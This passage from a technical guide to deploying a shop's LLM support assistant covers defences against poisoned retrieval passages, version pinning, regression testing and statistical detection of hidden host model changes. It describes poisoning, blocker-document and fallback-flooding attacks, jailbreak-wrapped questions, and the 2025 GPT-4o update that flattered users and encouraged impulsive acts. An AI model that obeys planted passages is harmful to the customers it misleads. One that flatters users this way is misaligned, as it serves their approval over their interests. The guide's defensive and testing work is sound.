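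Quan and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, which raised RAGSentinel's attack success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to at most 11%. But they assumed the attacker couldn't query the encoder. Their default encoder is public, so an attacker who guessed which one the shop used could test attacks on it.

PRA-RAG forms many small combinations of passages and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. On MS-MARCO, with 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, it reached 71% accuracy and a 1% attack success rate. Its proof requires most combinations to be clean. For example, ten passages make 45 pairs. Two poisoned passages leave 28 clean pairs, but three leave only 21, which is less than half. The proof limits only how far the combined embedding can move, so it doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

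A cheaper approach is to tell the model to ignore suspicious passages. The prompt in *ShieldRAG* (2026) tells it to drop conflicting documents and any that give a direct answer without context. The shop's own help page may say only "Returns: 30 days", so the shop would have to check that the model didn't discard it.

### Where voting fails

Voting needs several genuine passages that contain the answer, and often there aren't enough. In the web results that Shen and colleagues collected, only 19–31% of the retrieved documents contained the true answer word for word. With two or three such documents in every ten, two to four poisoned passages could tie or win the vote.

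If only one passage answers the question, its answer wins a vote among the passages whether or not it is true. Setiawan (2026) tested this case in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* by changing the answer in one genuine passage and placing it among four passages that didn't contain the answer. Three small models had instructions to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. When no passage had an answer, they answered at most 3% of the time. With the false passage present, they answered 41.6% of the time, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error, or about a quarter of all the questions.

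Setiawan also tried asking each model the same question without any passages, and abstaining if the two answers conflicted. This reduced the reply rate from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers to other questions. If the model is unsure without the passages, the software accepts the answer based on them. A model that knows nothing about the shop's new kettle would usually be unsure, so the check would rarely catch a false page about it. Tan and colleagues make the same objection to AstuteRAG and TrustRAG.

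An attacker who can plant many passages can also outvote the true ones. The shop can make this harder by giving each source one vote. It would group all the passages from a supplier's website and have the model give one answer based on them, so 20 false pages on that site would count no more than one. This doesn't help when several websites copy the same supplier's text, because they look like independent sources.

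Some filters reportedly work even when most passages are poisoned. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) reports that its filter, RAGDefender, cut the attack success rate from 99% to 18% with ten poisoned passages for every genuine one. A majority vote would fail at that ratio, so the filter presumably detects something distinctive about the poisoned text. Kumar and Sahaym's results suggest that such a filter should be tested on plain false statements before anyone relies on it. The paper also reports success rates of 73–80% for attacks on RobustRAG, far above the 15% that RobustRAG's developers found, although the two teams' tests differed.

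Long replies are difficult because voting works for short answers, such as a number, but not for whole paragraphs. RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's score for writing biographies from 78 to between 63 and 71, depending on the version. Questions that require combining facts cause a similar problem. For a customer returning a kettle received as a gift, one help page may give the returns period and another the rule for gifts, and neither page is enough to answer the question. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts. The shop could settle the returns period, the gift rule and the postage cost separately, then have the model write a reply using those facts.

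### When to abstain

Two sources can disagree without either being false. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people called Michael Jordan with different birth years. A system that always picks one answer would discard a correct one. The paper's method assigns a copy of the model to each document and has the copies debate, while another copy summarises the result. This improved accuracy over earlier methods, but a large gap remained, especially when the number of documents supporting each answer was uneven. The debate also exposes every copy to text that a hostile document may have influenced, a risk avoided by having each copy answer separately.

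*EvidentialRAG* (2026) gives a sensible policy for conflicts: answer if the sources agree, explain the disagreement if it matters, and abstain if the evidence can't support an answer. For the shop, abstaining means sending the email to staff with the conflicting passages. If 3% of the 2,000 daily emails led to a conflict and each took four minutes, staff would spend four hours a day on them.

Attackers can exploit abstention too. Tan and colleagues cite an attack in which a single "blocker" document makes a system refuse to answer a particular question. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies planted text that instead produces non-committal replies, which are harder to notice than refusals. The shop should count how often each source causes an abstention, since a sudden rise could mean someone has altered a page.

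Where a mistake could injure someone or cost a lot, it is useful to have a stricter rule that a single low-trust source may never decide the answer. This recommendation comes from design reasoning, not a published test. The rule can cover the same subjects that the purchasing manager reviews, and it needs code that checks which sources support the draft. If only the supplier's website says that a product is safe for infants, the assistant shouldn't repeat the claim, even with a citation. A supplier's warning shouldn't go straight into a reply either, but it is enough by itself to send the question to staff.

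### What citations can and can't do

A citation lets a reader check where a claim came from, but few readers do. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT's users were the most likely to check, yet they hovered over only about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. Users' satisfaction was still high.

Citations may also make a false answer more convincing. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites an experiment in which sources made people more confident and seemed to make the model's response more credible. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked random citations trusted those answers no more than answers without citations. Checking therefore seems to help, but a customer who checks a poisoned page will find that it supports the false claim.

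Citations are probably more useful to the shop's staff, who know which sources to trust. The review screen could show the supporting sentence and the source's owner beside each policy or safety claim. Ordinary code should confirm that the sentence appears in the retrieved passage and that any number in the draft matches the one in the sentence. These checks catch invented citations and copying errors, but not false sources.

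### When a supplier's page contradicts the shop's own

Suppose a customer's kettle fails after six weeks and they ask whether they can send it back. The question involves both shop policy and the product, so the software searches both collections. One help page says the shop accepts returns for 30 days, but three passages from the supplier's website say buyers have 90 days.

| Choice | What happens |
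|---|---|
| Put everything in one context window | The model may give either period |
| One vote per passage | "90 days" wins 3–1, although the shop's page is correct |
| One vote per source | A 1–1 tie, so staff answer |
| The shop's page decides shop policy | The draft says 30 days |
| Report both periods | The customer may think that the shop accepts returns for 90 days |
| Abstain whenever sources conflict | Staff answer, and anyone who can edit a supplier page can create more work for them |

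Here the software should follow the shop's page, because the shop sets its own returns policy, however many supplier pages contradict it. But the supplier may be describing a separate guarantee that covers this customer, so the software should also show staff the conflicting sentence. They can add the guarantee to the reply once they have confirmed it.

For an ordinary product fact, such as the kettle's capacity, the supplier's page should take precedence over a help page that may be years old. If the two disagree about safety, neither should take precedence automatically, and staff should answer the question, as they do while a safety change waits for review.

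## Setting a behavioural baseline and testing each model change

The shop's refund program works only if a model can tell "damaged" from "unwanted", and its drafts are useful only if the model copies the returns period correctly. The shop will have checked both on one version of one model. To find out whether a later version can still do both, the team needs to record how the old version does them while it is still running.

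Before launch, the shop needs to settle which version the application uses and until when, which behaviours the application depends on, how large a drop the shop can tolerate, and what happens when the host withdraws the version.

### Why security results may not carry over

A test of resistance to prompt injection applies only to the model version tested. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) tested 16 prompt-based attacks on several dated snapshots, or fixed copies, of OpenAI models. Success rates differed between snapshots of the same named model, most of all for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models also seemed more vulnerable after heavy compression, to two or three bits per number. That matters if the shop runs a small quarantined model on its own machines and later compresses it to save memory.

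The questions a model refuses can also change between versions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When they wrapped the questions in a popular jailbreak, a text meant to get a model to ignore its safety rules, GPT-4 answered 78% in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% and 96%. Without the jailbreak, GPT-4 answered fewer questions in June than in March, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%.

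The format of a tool call also affects security. Suppose a new version starts answering "Damaged." with a capital letter and a full stop, and the software doesn't enforce the permitted choices. The shop's program finds no match and sends the email to staff, which is slow but harmless. If the developers had written the condition so that only "unwanted" and "other" went to staff, the same formatting change would make the program pay refunds for answers such as "Unwanted." that should have gone to staff.

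### Pinning a version and planning for its end

A team pins a version by giving its exact name in every request, so that the host doesn't substitute a newer one. The name `gpt-5-2025-08-07` includes the snapshot's date. Newer Anthropic names, such as `claude-opus-5-5`, have no date, so the team should ask the host whether a name always refers to the same model. Even with a pinned name, the host may change how it runs the model.

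Every pin expires. OpenAI and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* give these minimum notice periods:

| Host | Type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Generally available | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Specialised variants, such as those for coding | 3 months |
| OpenAI | Previews | Much shorter, such as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | Publicly released | 60 days |

OpenAI can retire models on shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Its original GPT-5 snapshot shuts down on 11 December 2026, six months after the announcement. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November, the Monday after Black Friday, when few shops would want to change their customer service software. Requests to a retired Anthropic model fail. Amazon Bedrock and Google's hosting service set different retirement dates for the same models, so the team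 has to check the schedule of the company it buys from.

Providers can withdraw settings and tools as well as models. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, from the latest version of its programming interface, and requests that include it now return an error. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tool and the prompts it stored for developers to shut down on 30 November 2026, and told developers to move those prompts into their own code. The shop should therefore keep its prompts, test cases and past results in its own storage.

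The assistant also depends on the filter, embedding model and reranker, so each of these models needs an entry in the same list, with its version, settings, retirement date and the name of someone who watches that date. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in machine-readable form, so an automated weekly check could warn that person.

### What two snapshots of GPT-4 showed

Chen and colleagues' study showed that moving from one named model version to the next can break an application. It compared two dated snapshots that OpenAI offered to developers by name, so it does not prove that a host silently changed a model, though people often cite it for that.

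The most quoted result came from 50 easy programming problems. The researchers asked for code only and sent each answer straight to an online judge. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers in March and 10% in June. The rate fell mainly because the June version put a few formatting marks around its code, and the judge couldn't run code with those marks.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, objected that the researchers had checked whether the code ran as delivered, not whether it was correct, so the newer model's attempt to be helpful counted against it. A comment in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, cited a rescoring with the formatting fixed, in which the judge accepted 26 answers from March and 35 from June. The study's later version reports the same figures, as 52% and 70%. In Scientific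 American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it is very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

The critics were right that GPT-4 hadn't become worse at programming. But an application that ran its output directly would still have gone from failing about half the time to failing nine times in ten. The critics also noted that deployed code may break when a model's behaviour changes, even if its abilities don't.

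A regression suite should give each answer two scores, a strict one for the exact text the software receives and a loose one for the same text with harmless formatting removed. If only the strict score falls, the team can probably fix the prompt or the code that reads the answer. If both fall, the new version is worse at the task.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) found the same pattern in the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. On an instruction-following test, the strict score fell by 3.9 percentage points and the loose score by 0.04.

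### Writing down what the system depends on

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that teams manage a hosted model like any other software dependency. A team first writes production contracts, which are measurable rules about how the model must behave. It then groups its test cases into risk categories and scores each category separately, so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. A compatibility gate compares the scores with the contracts and, if a new version breaks one, blocks that version until somebody has reviewed it. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its database tests, produce valid formatting every time and have no security violations.

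One study tested seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Code for databases and logins stayed stable, while structured output varied much more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one of them the next.

This is thin evidence. Some of the comparisons were between small and large models, which are expected to differ, and Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition. They used the Claude website, which doesn't show exact version numbers, and 25 prompts are too few to establish how often such failures happen. They also describe the GPT-4 coding result as having occurred "without any version change". The trial does show that a small team can write such contracts and use them to catch real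 differences.

For the contents of the suite, Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, recommend three kinds of case:

- inputs at the edge of what the system should handle
- hostile or unsafe inputs, because hosts often adjust how models respond to them
- inputs that once failed and that a change to the prompt fixed, since a new model may not respond to the fix

Every incident after launch should become a new test case. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) says the comparison with the baseline should check for broken rules, such as a new factual error, a weaker refusal or a leak, rather than require identical wording.

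The shop's contract might look like this:

| Behaviour | Test cases | What blocks a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the right reason for a refund request | 250 past emails | A clear drop, or a score below 90% |
| Uses exactly one of the four permitted reasons | The same 250 | More than 5 failures |
| Ignores planted text | 300 attacks, 100 of them new each time | Any success that the old version resisted |
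| States the returns period correctly | 100 questions with the help page supplied | Any wrong number |
| Leaves disputed safety claims to staff | 50 questions | Any claim repeated to the customer |

The tolerance for each error depends on what else would catch it. A badly formatted reason only sends an email to staff, so the shop can accept a few. Staff skim the drafts and nothing else reliably catches a wrong returns period, so a single one stops the release until somebody investigates. The contract doesn't need a line for the refund amount, because payment code sets that whichever model is running.

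Even if all 300 attacks fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. The 100 new attacks should be adaptive and target the new version.

For each case, the team should save the complete context window, including the retrieved passages, along with the raw output and any tool calls.

### Counting the outcomes that changed

An average score can stay level while some individual cases improve and others get worse. Xu and Wu asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each. They called a question reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the strict score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3% of the questions became reliably worse and 11.3% reliably better. All nine of their comparisons contained changes in both directions.

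Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic, D, that makes such movement visible. Let g(x) be the outcome that a version of the system chooses for request x, such as answering, abstaining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. Then:

D = share of requests for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Suppose the shop runs its 250 refund emails through both versions and gets these results:

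| Outcome with the old version | Outcome with the new version | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the new version | Same as the old version | 237 |
| Sent to staff | Refund requested | 8 |
| Refund requested | Sent to staff | 5 |

Thirteen outcomes changed, so D is 13/250, or 5.2%. The total number of refund requests rose by only three, so nobody would have noticed the changes from the total alone. The eight emails that now lead to a refund are the ones to read first.

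Some of those changes may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same email differently if asked twice. The team should run the old version twice and calculate D between the two runs. If that gives 1.6%, most of the 5.2% probably comes from the new version. Chen and colleagues ran this check on an opinion survey. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the March and June snapshots. Rerunning the March snapshot changed 2.8% of answers, and rerunning the June snapshot changed 7.0%.

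D counts improvements and failures alike, and a wrongly paid refund the same as an unnecessary referral to staff. It also misses changes in what an answer says. If the old version told a customer "30 days" and the new one says "90 days", both outcomes are recorded as "answered" and D stays at zero. Abbas and colleagues therefore advise pairing D with a correctness score and testing each update on fresh cases as well as the permanent ones.

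### How many cases are enough

Suppose the old version gives the right refund reason 95% of the time, and the shop wants to detect a drop to 90% in the new one. Statisticians usually ask for a 5% significance level, meaning the test would give a false alarm 5% of the time if the two versions were equally good, and 80% power, meaning it would detect a real drop of this size 80% of the time. If each version is tested on a separate sample of emails, the shop needs about 434 emails per version.

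The calculation is short. For success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases per version is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. Here the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 432. A common variant, which uses the average of the two rates when allowing for false alarms, gives 434.

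With a smaller suite of 100 separate emails per version, the shop would miss this drop nearly three times out of four, and might mistake the lack of a significant difference for proof that the versions are equally good.

Testing both model versions on the same emails usually helps. Some emails are hard for any model, and with separate samples, one version may get more of them by chance. Pairing the tests this way largely removes that chance difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing generally because it makes the comparison more sensitive at no extra cost.

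In the formula given by Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, pairing subtracts a term from the square brackets:

2ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same cases. At zero, pairing doesn't reduce the number of cases needed. At 0.5, the shop needs about 227 emails, and would expect roughly 14 to get worse, 3 to get better and the rest to come out the same. Across 40 comparisons on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that paired tests needed a median of 2.15 times fewer cases than a standard formula for separate samples.

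The shop won't know its own correlation until it has run two versions, so 250 emails is a reasonable start but might be too few. Each email should also describe a different problem, because ten versions of one complaint about a kettle provide much less information than ten different complaints. Testing many categories raises the chance of a false alarm. If the shop ran five separate tests at the 5% level on an unchanged model, it would have up to a 23% chance of at least one. It could use a stricter level for each test, which requires more cases, or rerun a failed category with new emails before rejecting the version.

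### When every test passes

A test suite can only catch problems that somebody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's testing did not stop the release.

OpenAI's update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The offline tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because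 the trial users had responded well.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A support assistant with the same fault would agree too readily that a customer is owed a refund, and customers would probably rate it highly, so the shop can't use customer satisfaction to approve an update. It should add test cases where the correct reply is unwelcome, such as a customer who threatens a bad review unless the shop accepts a return after 45 days.

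It should also give weight to qualitative judgements like those OpenAI overruled. Two experienced staff could read 50 drafts from each version without knowing which is which, and have authority to delay the release. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the measurements look good.

### Changing one thing at a time, in stages

Badagi and colleagues advise testing a new model with the existing prompts first, then changing the prompts and testing again. If a team changes both at once and results get worse, it can't tell which change was responsible. The old prompts may suit the new model badly, so a poor result in the first run isn't a reason to reject the model. The first run measures the effect of the model change, and the second measures how much of any lost performance better prompts can recover.

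Sometimes the team can't keep everything else the same. For example, if the new version rejects the old temperature setting, the team has to remove it before running the suite. They can often run the old version without the setting too, to see how much removing it changes the results.

In the next stage, the new version can read the same live email as the old one for a few days. It writes drafts that nobody sends, and its tool calls are recorded but not carried out. This roughly doubles the model bill for those days. If a different company hosts the new version, the test also sends customers' emails to that company, so the privacy review has to come first.

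The shop could then let the new version answer 5% of customers, about 100 emails a day, with staff approving every refund. It should assign versions by customer rather than by email, so that nobody can get a different version by writing again. The old version keeps answering everyone else at the same time, so a rush of Christmas returns affects both groups and isn't mistaken for a fault in the model.

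Three days at this level would give 300 emails, which have only a 26% chance of including a fault that affects one email in a thousand. A small rollout finds common problems and limits the harm from rarer ones, but it can't replace the planted attacks in the suite. OpenAI took about two days to extend its faulty update from the first general users to all of them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used the service each week.

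All this work has to fit within the notice period. If the shop reads the announcement the day it arrives and has 60 days, it might spend ten days on the suite, two weeks on prompts and three weeks on the rollout, leaving about two weeks for problems.

### A fallback that works

The simplest fallback is to return to the old model version while it is still available. The shop should keep its prompts, settings and code together as one numbered release, because running an old model with new prompts creates an untested combination.

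A team could keep the old version only for the emails that the new one handles worse, if it could identify them. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested ways to identify such cases across six model changes and six benchmarks, and found no single signal that worked for everything. The new model's confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while comparing the two versions' probabilities worked best for harder maths and code. The study presents selective fallback to the old version as a proof of concept, and it would work only until the host retired that version.

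After that, the shop needs a fallback model, preferably from another host, that has passed the same suite. An untested fallback is a security risk. If the application switches to a weaker model whenever the main one is overloaded, an attacker can flood the shop with long emails to overload the main model, then send the planted text to the weaker one.

The last resort is to work without a model. Staff would need about 133 hours a day to handle all 2,000 daily emails at four minutes each, so the shop can't simply send them every email. But the refund program needs a model only to choose one of four reasons, and signed-in customers can pick the reason from a menu instead. The software can send everyone else a link to the help pages and put emails that mention injury or fire at the front of the staff queue.

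Badagi and colleagues warn that a recovery path without its own test scenario is untested. Before launch, and again every few months, the shop can make its test system return the error for a retired model. The team can then check that emails reach the second model or the staff queue, that no refund goes out twice, and that someone on the team gets a message saying the main model is no longer available.

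## Detecting unannounced changes in a hosted model

Pinning a version fixes the model's name, but the host can still change the servers, the settings and any text it adds to each request. A regression suite can reveal the effect of such a change, but only when somebody runs it. The shop therefore has to decide how to detect changes between runs, how many false alarms its staff can handle, and who responds to an alarm.

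### What can change behind a fixed name

In August 2025, some users of Claude Sonnet 4 began getting worse answers, although they were still requesting the same model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three faults in the software and servers that ran its models. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer context windows. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes dropped the most probable next token.

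Users complained early in August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from normal variation and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It began deploying a fix for the routing error on 4 September. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

For a shop with 2,000 emails a day, 0.8% is 16 emails and 16% is 320. The shop's actual number could have been much higher or lower, because follow-up requests tended to go to the same faulty server. It also depended on the company hosting the model, since the routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock.

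Instructions can change too. In 2025, this happened three times to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that the employee hadn't asked anyone to confirm the change, and that xAI removed it after users spotted it in Grok's public prompt. In May, Grok started bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change that bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). In July, an update accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

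The shop writes its own instructions, so a change to a chatbot's prompt wouldn't affect its assistant. But the more of a host's software the shop builds on, the more the host can change. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in March and April 2026 that harmed the company's coding assistant and its kit for building agents, while the plain programming interface (API) stayed the same. One change added a prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing found no loss, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop.

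A host could, in principle, label each configuration. OpenAI's older API returns a `system_fingerprint` with each reply, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign of change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values, and no value made up more than 18.8% of any name's replies. Four of the six names were dated snapshots, so pinning didn't help. An alarm based on this field would go off constantly, and OpenAI has now deprecated the field, so the shop has to test what the model produces.

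### Comparing two sets of replies

One way to do this is to ask whether today's replies could plausibly have come from the same model as last month's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turn that question into a statistical test:

1. The team chooses a set of prompts, such as 25 passages for the model to continue.
2. It collects about ten replies to each prompt as a reference, with the model's usual randomness switched on.
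3. Later, it collects about ten more replies to each prompt.
4. Software takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same character or token.
5. It then calculates whether replies are more alike within each set than between the two sets.

The distance between the sets is:

distance = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new

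Suppose two old replies match in 30% of positions on average, two new ones in 32%, and an old and a new one in 25%. The distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.12. For an unchanged model, it would be close to zero. Software then calculates how often chance alone would produce a distance this large.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money. When Gao and colleagues substituted a different model, the test nearly always detected the substitution, except with some pairs of closely related Llama models.

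They also tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024. An endpoint is one model as served by one host. All 31 served Llama models whose weights Meta had published, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the originals, some by as much as if the host had substituted another model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

The shop can't run a closed model itself, so it has to use the host's earlier replies as its reference. Comparing new replies with them can reveal a change, but not whether the host was serving the advertised model to begin with. This limitation matters most with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different replies from the official versions. According to the paper, passing doesn't certify a seller,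 because the test covers only the prompts it used.

### Tracking the probabilities of a single token

A reply shows which token the model picked, but not how probable the other candidates were. Some hosts also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its top candidates. These provide so much more information that one token can be enough to detect a change.

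Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. The values vary slightly between identical requests, since requests run on different hardware and alongside other users' requests. The researchers therefore average several responses and calculate a statistic, S:

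S = (1/n) × Σ |old average for token i − new average for token i|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared among the candidates. With only two tokens, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Old average | New average | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.50 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

S is (0.10 + 0.20) / 2, or 0.15. In ordinary terms, the probability of "It" has risen from about 30% to 37%.

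A permutation test checks whether 0.15 is more than normal variation. Suppose each average comes from ten responses. The software mixes all 20, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates S, repeating this 1,000 times. If four of the random splits give 0.15 or more, the p-value is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, and a team with a 1% threshold would raise an alarm.

The test needs enough responses. With only three old and three new ones, the p-value can't fall below 10% even if the model has changed completely, because there are only 20 ways to split the six responses and two of them give the largest possible S.

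To compare methods, the researchers made 290 altered copies of five small open models, with changes ranging from a single training step to severe damage. The detection score below is roughly the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
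| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for one round of sampling an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The 95% confidence intervals for the top two scores overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. The low score for Model Equality Testing is partly due to its published settings. In a later comparison on nine models, it scored 0.88 with the randomness turned off, at $67 a year.

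The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many hosts, returned them. A host can also add restrictions later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output, though its own API still accepted a limit of one.

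### Watching near-ties

When a host returns only text, a team can look for prompts to which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts border inputs and the method that uses them B3IT.

The method relies on how temperature affects the choice of token. A model gives each candidate a score. If only two candidates matter, the probability of choosing the first is:

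P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is its lead over the second and T is the temperature. Suppose a tiny change to the model raises that lead by 0.01.

| Input | P at temperature 1 | P at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tied: lead goes from 0 to 0.01 | 50% to 50.2% | 50% to 99.995% |
| Clear winner: lead goes from 5 to 5.01 | 99.33% to 99.34% | 100% to 100% |

Dividing by 0.001 multiplies the lead by a thousand. The tied input therefore goes from an even split to almost always giving the same answer, while the other input's output shows no change. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, nearly any small change to the model becomes increasingly easy to detect on a tied input and impossible to detect on the rest. Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round their numbers, and small variations between requests can change which of two nearly tied answers comes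 out ahead.

To set up B3IT, the team sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps five whose replies don't all start with the same token. It records 50 replies to each of these border inputs. At every later check, it sends each one three more times. If all three replies to a prompt start with the same token, its top tokens are probably no longer tied. The team needs several border inputs because an unchanged model would give three identical answers to a perfectly tied prompt a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

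On altered open models, B3IT scored 0.9 at about $2.20 a year. The researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints and found border inputs on 73–78% of them, depending on how thoroughly they searched. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints from a different list for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The host Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog. It had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

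All 131 endpoints were cheap, so the trial is weak evidence about the most expensive models. B3IT failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token wasn't visible. It also needs a temperature setting, so it doesn't work with the latest version of Anthropic's API.

### Suspected changes that nobody confirmed

In the largest field trial of log-probability tracking, Chauvin and colleagues sampled 189 endpoints from ten hosts every hour for more than four months. They replaced the permutation test with a strict rule. They compared each run of 24 responses with the 24 before it, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights, where users might have expected more stability.

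They found none among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. That is reassuring, but the endpoints were observed for a combined 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be about 0.4 changes per endpoint a year. The rule also would not have counted small changes. The result suggests that many of the fingerprint changes Ristea and Mavroudis recorded the following spring were harmless maintenance, although nobody has measured both at the same time.

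The trial has no ground truth, so it can't establish how many of the 37 flagged changes were real or how many real changes the rule missed. The researchers asked some of the hosts about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly.

Even a real change may not matter. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens looked different but their probabilities had stayed the same, which probably means the host had changed how it converts tokens into text. Gao and colleagues compared their distance with differences in accuracy on programming problems and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). The shop's refund decisions can stay the same after a big change in style, but even a slight change can break the format of a tool call.

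Harmful changes can also escape detection. If a host made replies shorter at busy times, the first token might stay the same, so a test that checks only that token would miss the change. Faults that affect few requests are even harder to detect. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, an hourly probe would reach a wrong server about once every five days, and a daily average would combine that response with 23 normal ones, hiding most of the effect. *API-TAIL* (2026) is designed to detect hosts that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model, by checking for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. It should cause fewer false alarms because an honest host's settings tend to shift all replies together.

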